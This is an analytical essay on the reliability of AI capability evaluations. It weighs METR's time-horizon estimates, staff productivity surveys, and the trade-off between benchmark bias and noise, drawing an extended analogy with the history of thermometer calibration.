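Developers have also tried to measure acceleration by asking staff how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had made them slower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

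METR's own survey in May 2026 produced more consistent answers. METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies, and answers to different questions about value were moderately correlated. The median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. But respondents could still have made similar errors, and METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

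Better wording and more respondents would fix some of these faults, but not the main one, which is that respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. They rarely find out, so correcting their answers would require a trial.

Researchers have looked for substitutes. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

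Self-reports are still used. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI would need to make researchers roughly ten times as productive to double the overall rate of progress, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is weak support for either number, because Cotra squares an uncertain factor of 2 to 3 in part of the calculation, which gives a range of 4 to 9, and nobody has checked the staff's estimates against timed work.

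## Whether low early precision should count against a method

An evaluator who needs a test this month can't wait to see which new methods improve, and must often choose between an established benchmark with small error bars and a new method with large ones. Which is safer depends on how much bias each test has and what the evaluator wants to know.

### How bias and chance error add up

The typical total error of a score combines its bias with its chance error:

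total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose an established test overstates a model's true level by 8 points and has a standard error of 1 point. Its total error is √(64 + 1), or about 8.1 points. A new test overstates the level by only 2 points but has a standard error of 6, so its total error is √(4 + 36), or about 6.3 points. The new test is already more accurate overall, even though it is noisier. Quadrupling the number of items in each test would halve both standard errors. The new test's total error would fall to about 3.6 points, while the established test's would stay at about 8.0 because nearly all of it is bias.

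The choice of test can change if the evaluator only wants to know which of two models is better. If the established test overstates every model's score by 8 points, subtracting one score from another removes the bias. The table compares the tests on two models whose true scores are 5 points apart, assuming that the new test's bias is the same for both models.

| | Established test | New test | New test with four times the items |
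|---|---|---|---|
| Total error in one model's score | 8.1 points | 6.3 points | 3.6 points |
| Chance of the right order if the established test's bias is equal for both models | over 99.9% | 72% | 88% |
| Chance of the right order if the established test favours the weaker model by 6 points | 24% | 72% | 88% |

With equal bias, the new test would need 36 times as many items to rank models as well as the established one. With unequal bias, the established test usually ranks the models in the wrong order, and adding items makes this error more likely. With four times as many items, it would get the order right only 8% of the time.

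Giving every model the same test doesn't guarantee that their scores are equally biased. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which discusses tests of how often attacks get past a model's safeguards, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For instance, the airline booking test that idle agents often pass inflates weak agents' scores most.

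### Why the bias is usually unknown at the start

An evaluator can estimate a new test's standard error from the test's own results, but estimating its bias requires comparing those results with trusted values, which nobody has for most capabilities.

Noise makes the bias harder to detect even when trusted values exist. If each score has a standard error of 6 points, an evaluator would need trusted values for about 70 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point bias. Fewer models are needed to show that the new test's total error is smaller than the established test's. Its bias only has to be below about 5.4 points, and a dozen models would be just enough to show that if the estimated bias were 2 points. Both sample sizes assume that the errors are independent between models, which is optimistic when every model takes the same items.

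In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) advise economists to learn a measure's errors from a validation sample designed for the purpose, because a random sample supports sound conclusions even if the measure is badly biased. METR could apply this advice by choosing some of its longest tasks at random and paying people to complete them. Most of those tasks have only estimated completion times, and the few that people have completed are a poor guide to the errors in the other estimates unless those few are typical.

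It would also help if several organisations measured the same thing separately. In Costa's audit of forecasting data, the results were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 equally large sources. Costa concludes that too few programmes overlap to estimate the bias of any one of them. Critics can often say what might cause a bias without knowing how large it is. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites five systematic differences that METR listed between its tasks and real ones, but the list doesn't show how much each difference affects the results.

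### The case against leniency

People tend to repeat an estimate without its interval. According to Understanding AI, METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress, although the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein had warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." People can also lose track of which version of an estimate they are citing. Newsroom America reported in November that METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months. The original headline figure was seven months, and four months is close to a later estimate that covers only models released since 2023.

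A noisy record also lets readers find the trend they expect. With the version 1.1 data, METR gives doubling times of 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. It gives an interval only for the 131-day estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new version, settled on ten times a year and took this as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away. Some of the difference between the three rates may be real acceleration, but readers could have cited the slowest or the fastest to support what they already expected.

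Critics add that these conclusions can rest on very little evidence. *How to game the METR plot* objects to judging timelines, national rivalries and individual models from 14 samples. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

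Chance error can turn into bias when people choose which results to publish. If a developer ran ten new tests, each with an independent standard error of 6 points, and published only the most flattering result, luck would raise the published score by about 9 points on average, more than the established test's 8-point bias. Dell and Rambachan have a similar worry about AI-generated data, because researchers who can easily produce many measures have to choose which to report.

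The strongest objection is that decisions have deadlines, and a method that will be precise next year doesn't help a developer who is about to release a model. It is also hard to hold anyone to a promise of later precision, because they can answer each disappointing result with another promise. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and within weeks described the new version as nearly saturated.

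### The case for leniency

Unlike most faults, chance error has a known remedy, and the work required can be estimated in advance. Bias can have many causes, and a method's developers have to find the cause before they can fix it. Rejecting every method with wide intervals would therefore favour tests whose main fault, such as the shifts caused by wording that Jo and Wilson describe, doesn't show in their error bars.

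Such a rule would also discourage tests of long, realistic work. A benchmark can contain 5,000 multiple-choice questions at moderate cost. If a team wanted 5,000 tasks that each take a person 30 hours, timing one person on each would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 working years. Early tests of long tasks will therefore contain few tasks and give noisy results, even if their makers choose the tasks well.

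Using a method also exposes faults that its designers didn't foresee, such as the loopholes and confusing instructions that METR found in its own tasks. If the designers publish their data, outsiders can find other faults.

Early use sometimes changes what evaluators think they should measure. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares this with car safety, where attention moved from drivers' mistakes to how well a car protects its occupants, and later to pedestrians and cyclists. Its AI example is generated code that works but that users often misunderstand. Evaluators who found this after release could add a test of how readable the code is.

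These are good reasons to keep developing a noisy method and to publish its results, but weaker reasons to base a decision on it before it becomes more precise. They apply only to errors that more data can reduce. For example, rerunning the same tasks wouldn't show which of the curves Barry compared for METR (2026) is right.

### How thermometers improved without a prior standard

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how thermometers became trustworthy without a trusted standard to check them against. The problem was circular. A thermometer shows how far a liquid has expanded, and converting this into a temperature requires knowing how the liquid expands as it gets hotter, which one needs a thermometer to find out.

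The choice of liquid made a large difference to thermometer readings. NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* compare thermometers calibrated to match at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, instead of trying to determine which type was right. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass read 354.0 and 360.5. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault chose air thermometers for high temperatures.

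Regnault's check tested consistency, so an instrument that is always wrong in the same way would pass it. Granados Mateo says in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but had not proved it correct. The check was still enough to reject some instruments.

Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. In Chang's example, Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the mixing vessel's own temperature affected the result. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, mixing them, and then repeating the experiment with the vessel at the temperature the mixture reached.

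Suppose the correct temperature is 60 degrees, and each reading is a weighted average of four-fifths the correct temperature and one-fifth the vessel's starting temperature. If the vessel starts at 50 degrees, the first reading is 58. If it then starts at 58, the next reading is 59.6, and the one after that is about 59.9. The readings approach 60 even though nobody knew the correct temperature beforehand.

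Some attempts fail, as the potter Josiah Wedgwood's did. He measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, but had no good reason to assume that clay shrinks evenly as the temperature rises. According to the NYU notes, the standards his critics preferred were just as poorly established, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Having a weak foundation therefore didn't predict which method would last.

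### How far the comparison with thermometers holds for AI

Temperature had the advantage of being stable. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) argues that measurements can become more precise only if the thing they measure is stable enough. His examples include Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Early measurements gave two or three significant figures, and results from different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. By 2014, scientists knew the constant to at least nine figures, and its value had not changed in the meantime.

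The leading AI model changes every few months, so the thing being measured keeps changing. If the liquids in Chang's example had been 10 degrees hotter with each attempt, the readings would have settled into being 2.5 degrees too low, however many more attempts were made. METR has a similar problem when it finishes a set of longer tasks after models have learned to do them.

A particular model can be stable, though, if its developer releases the weights. Perrier (2025) warns in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems may change internally in ways that evaluators can't observe. This is a problem with online products, but evaluators can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it on every new version of a test. Such models could serve as fixed reference points, as boiling water did for thermometers.

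Boiling water became a good reference point only after scientists specified the pressure, the vessel and the position of the thermometer. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 degrees before it boiled. Evaluators would likewise have to fix the agent software, computing resources and time limits. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for version 1.1, partly because some were no longer available. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's audit had a METR horizon.

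A more serious difference from thermometry is that an AI benchmark can influence what it measures. Developers train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, so a score that tracked a capability well last year may overstate it this year, even if the test hasn't changed.

Training also weakens the evidence from agreement between methods. In the nineteenth century, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and the results converged at around −40 degrees. These instruments depended on different physical effects. By contrast, if developers train on coding tasks that a program can mark, scores on every benchmark of such tasks may rise together. Agreement between one of these benchmarks and a randomised trial would be much better evidence.

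Regnault's check also relied on temperature having a single value in any given situation, whereas an AI model's time horizon depends on the kind of work. Kwa's January note for METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, but METR's original software suite put it at about two hours. Two AI tests can therefore disagree without either being faulty.

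Theory also eventually helped improve temperature measurement. *Measurement in Science* describes a cycle in which more stable thermometers allowed sharper tests of theory, and better theory led to more stable thermometers. Perrier finds no general theory of measurement for AI that could play this role. Chang's history is a good reason not to demand a perfect standard before starting, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI evaluation will become accurate just because its makers keep refining it.

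### How much precision each use needs

Kwa writes that METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. At a factor of two, a model with an estimated horizon of 4 hours would have a 95% interval of 2 to 8 hours, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling.

That is precise enough to rule out extreme claims. A claim that the same model's horizon is really 40 hours would be 3.3 doublings, or more than six standard errors, from the estimate. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, although a bias in the human times might. A method at this stage can also show that a model is far behind the leaders.

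An imprecise method can also track a trend over a long enough period. If twelve leading models came out at even intervals over three years, capability doubled every 131 days, and the estimates had independent errors of half a doubling, the 95% interval for the doubling time would be about 118 to 147 days. METR's interval for models since 2023 is somewhat wider, at 107 to 161 days. But with four models over six months, the interval would range from almost no progress to nearly twice the usual rate, which is too wide to support most claims about a recent acceleration.

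A bias that multiplies every horizon by the same amount has little effect on a trend. Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, but that this shifts forecasts by no more than about a year. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

Early imprecision should count most heavily against a method when it is used to rank models with similar capabilities. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model's horizon is 10% longer than another's, METR would need roughly 200 times as many tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks might reduce this to about 100 times as many. An established benchmark may rank such models much better, even if it has a large bias, provided that the bias is similar for both models and the benchmark isn't saturated.

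A safety threshold depends on a model's absolute level, so bias in the estimate doesn't cancel out as it can when models are compared. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions once a model's horizon reaches 24 hours. If the developer acts only when the estimate reaches 24 hours, there is an even chance that a model exactly at the threshold won't trigger the precautions. A more cautious rule would act when the upper end of the interval reaches 24 hours. If the upper end is twice the estimate, precautions would start at an estimate of 12 hours, about four months earlier than under the first rule at the recent rate of progress. The upper end for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, and an interval that wide would start precautions almost eleven months earlier.

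The cautious rule puts a developer with a noisy test at a disadvantage, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a more precise one. If the rule used the estimate alone, noise would sometimes help the developer. Neither rule protects against an unknown bias, so a threshold shouldn't depend on a single method, new or established.

Some safety questions also concern very high success rates, which take far more data to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each level of task length. If a model passed all 300, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such tasks was below about 1%. METR's version 1.1 had 228 tasks in total. The tasks would also need to be almost free of mistakes, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of them were impossible.

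### Signs that a method is maturing

A promise to improve precision is testable if it includes a number and a date. The makers of the imagined new test could say that by June they will have 2.25 times as many items, and that this will cut the standard error from 6 points to 4. If the error is still close to 6 in June, they have misunderstood where it comes from.

METR's version 1.1 allows a rough check of this kind. It has 34% more tasks than the original, so if tasks were interchangeable, the intervals should have become about 14% narrower on a logarithmic scale. METR re-estimated 14 models and lists the old and new figures side by side for seven of them. Among those seven, only the intervals for Opus 4.5 and o3 narrowed by at least that much (40% and 19%). Claude Opus 4's interval narrowed by 9%, those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 barely changed, and those for both versions of GPT-4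 widened. This prediction is a little unfair, because METR added many long tasks, which are most informative about strong models. A better prediction would account for the lengths of the new tasks, and METR could publish one before its next revision.

New estimates should also fall inside the old 95% intervals about 95% of the time, and six of the seven did. The exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes was below the old lower limit of 4.0. One miss in seven isn't alarming by itself, but fewer than 5% of estimates should have missed because most of the tasks were the same. If later revisions produced more misses, the published intervals would be too narrow.

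A method is less likely to succeed by accident on unseen models. Its makers could finalize it in June, then predict how models released in the autumn will do on tasks those models haven't yet attempted. They should compare their errors with those of a simple forecast, such as one based only on release dates. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge would have failed a test like this because it overrated newer models.

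Published corrections are a good sign if they don't all favour the same conclusion. If errors were equally likely to push a result either way, five corrections would all point in the same direction only one time in 16. A long run of corrections in one direction suggests that a method's developers are looking harder for some kinds of error than for others.

Version 1.1 lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, so its corrections went both ways for individual models but made overall progress look faster. METR's correction to its curve fitting in March made progress look slightly slower, which is better evidence of even-handedness than the mixed changes to individual models in version 1.1.

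Developers of an evaluation method should also state where it stops working. METR, for example, marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with time horizons, especially as test suites grow to include longer tasks. Readers could then see whether the relationship between how long a task takes humans and AI success still holds for the longer tasks.

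AI evaluators could already run a close equivalent of Regnault's check. Two teams would write separate sets of tasks from the same specification and test the same models on both. If the results differed by more than the intervals allow, the specification would be too vague to define a single quantity. METR admits it revised its tasks without a rigid rule for selecting them. The models should cover the whole range of ability, as Costa recommends, and include some open-weight ones that a third team could test years later.
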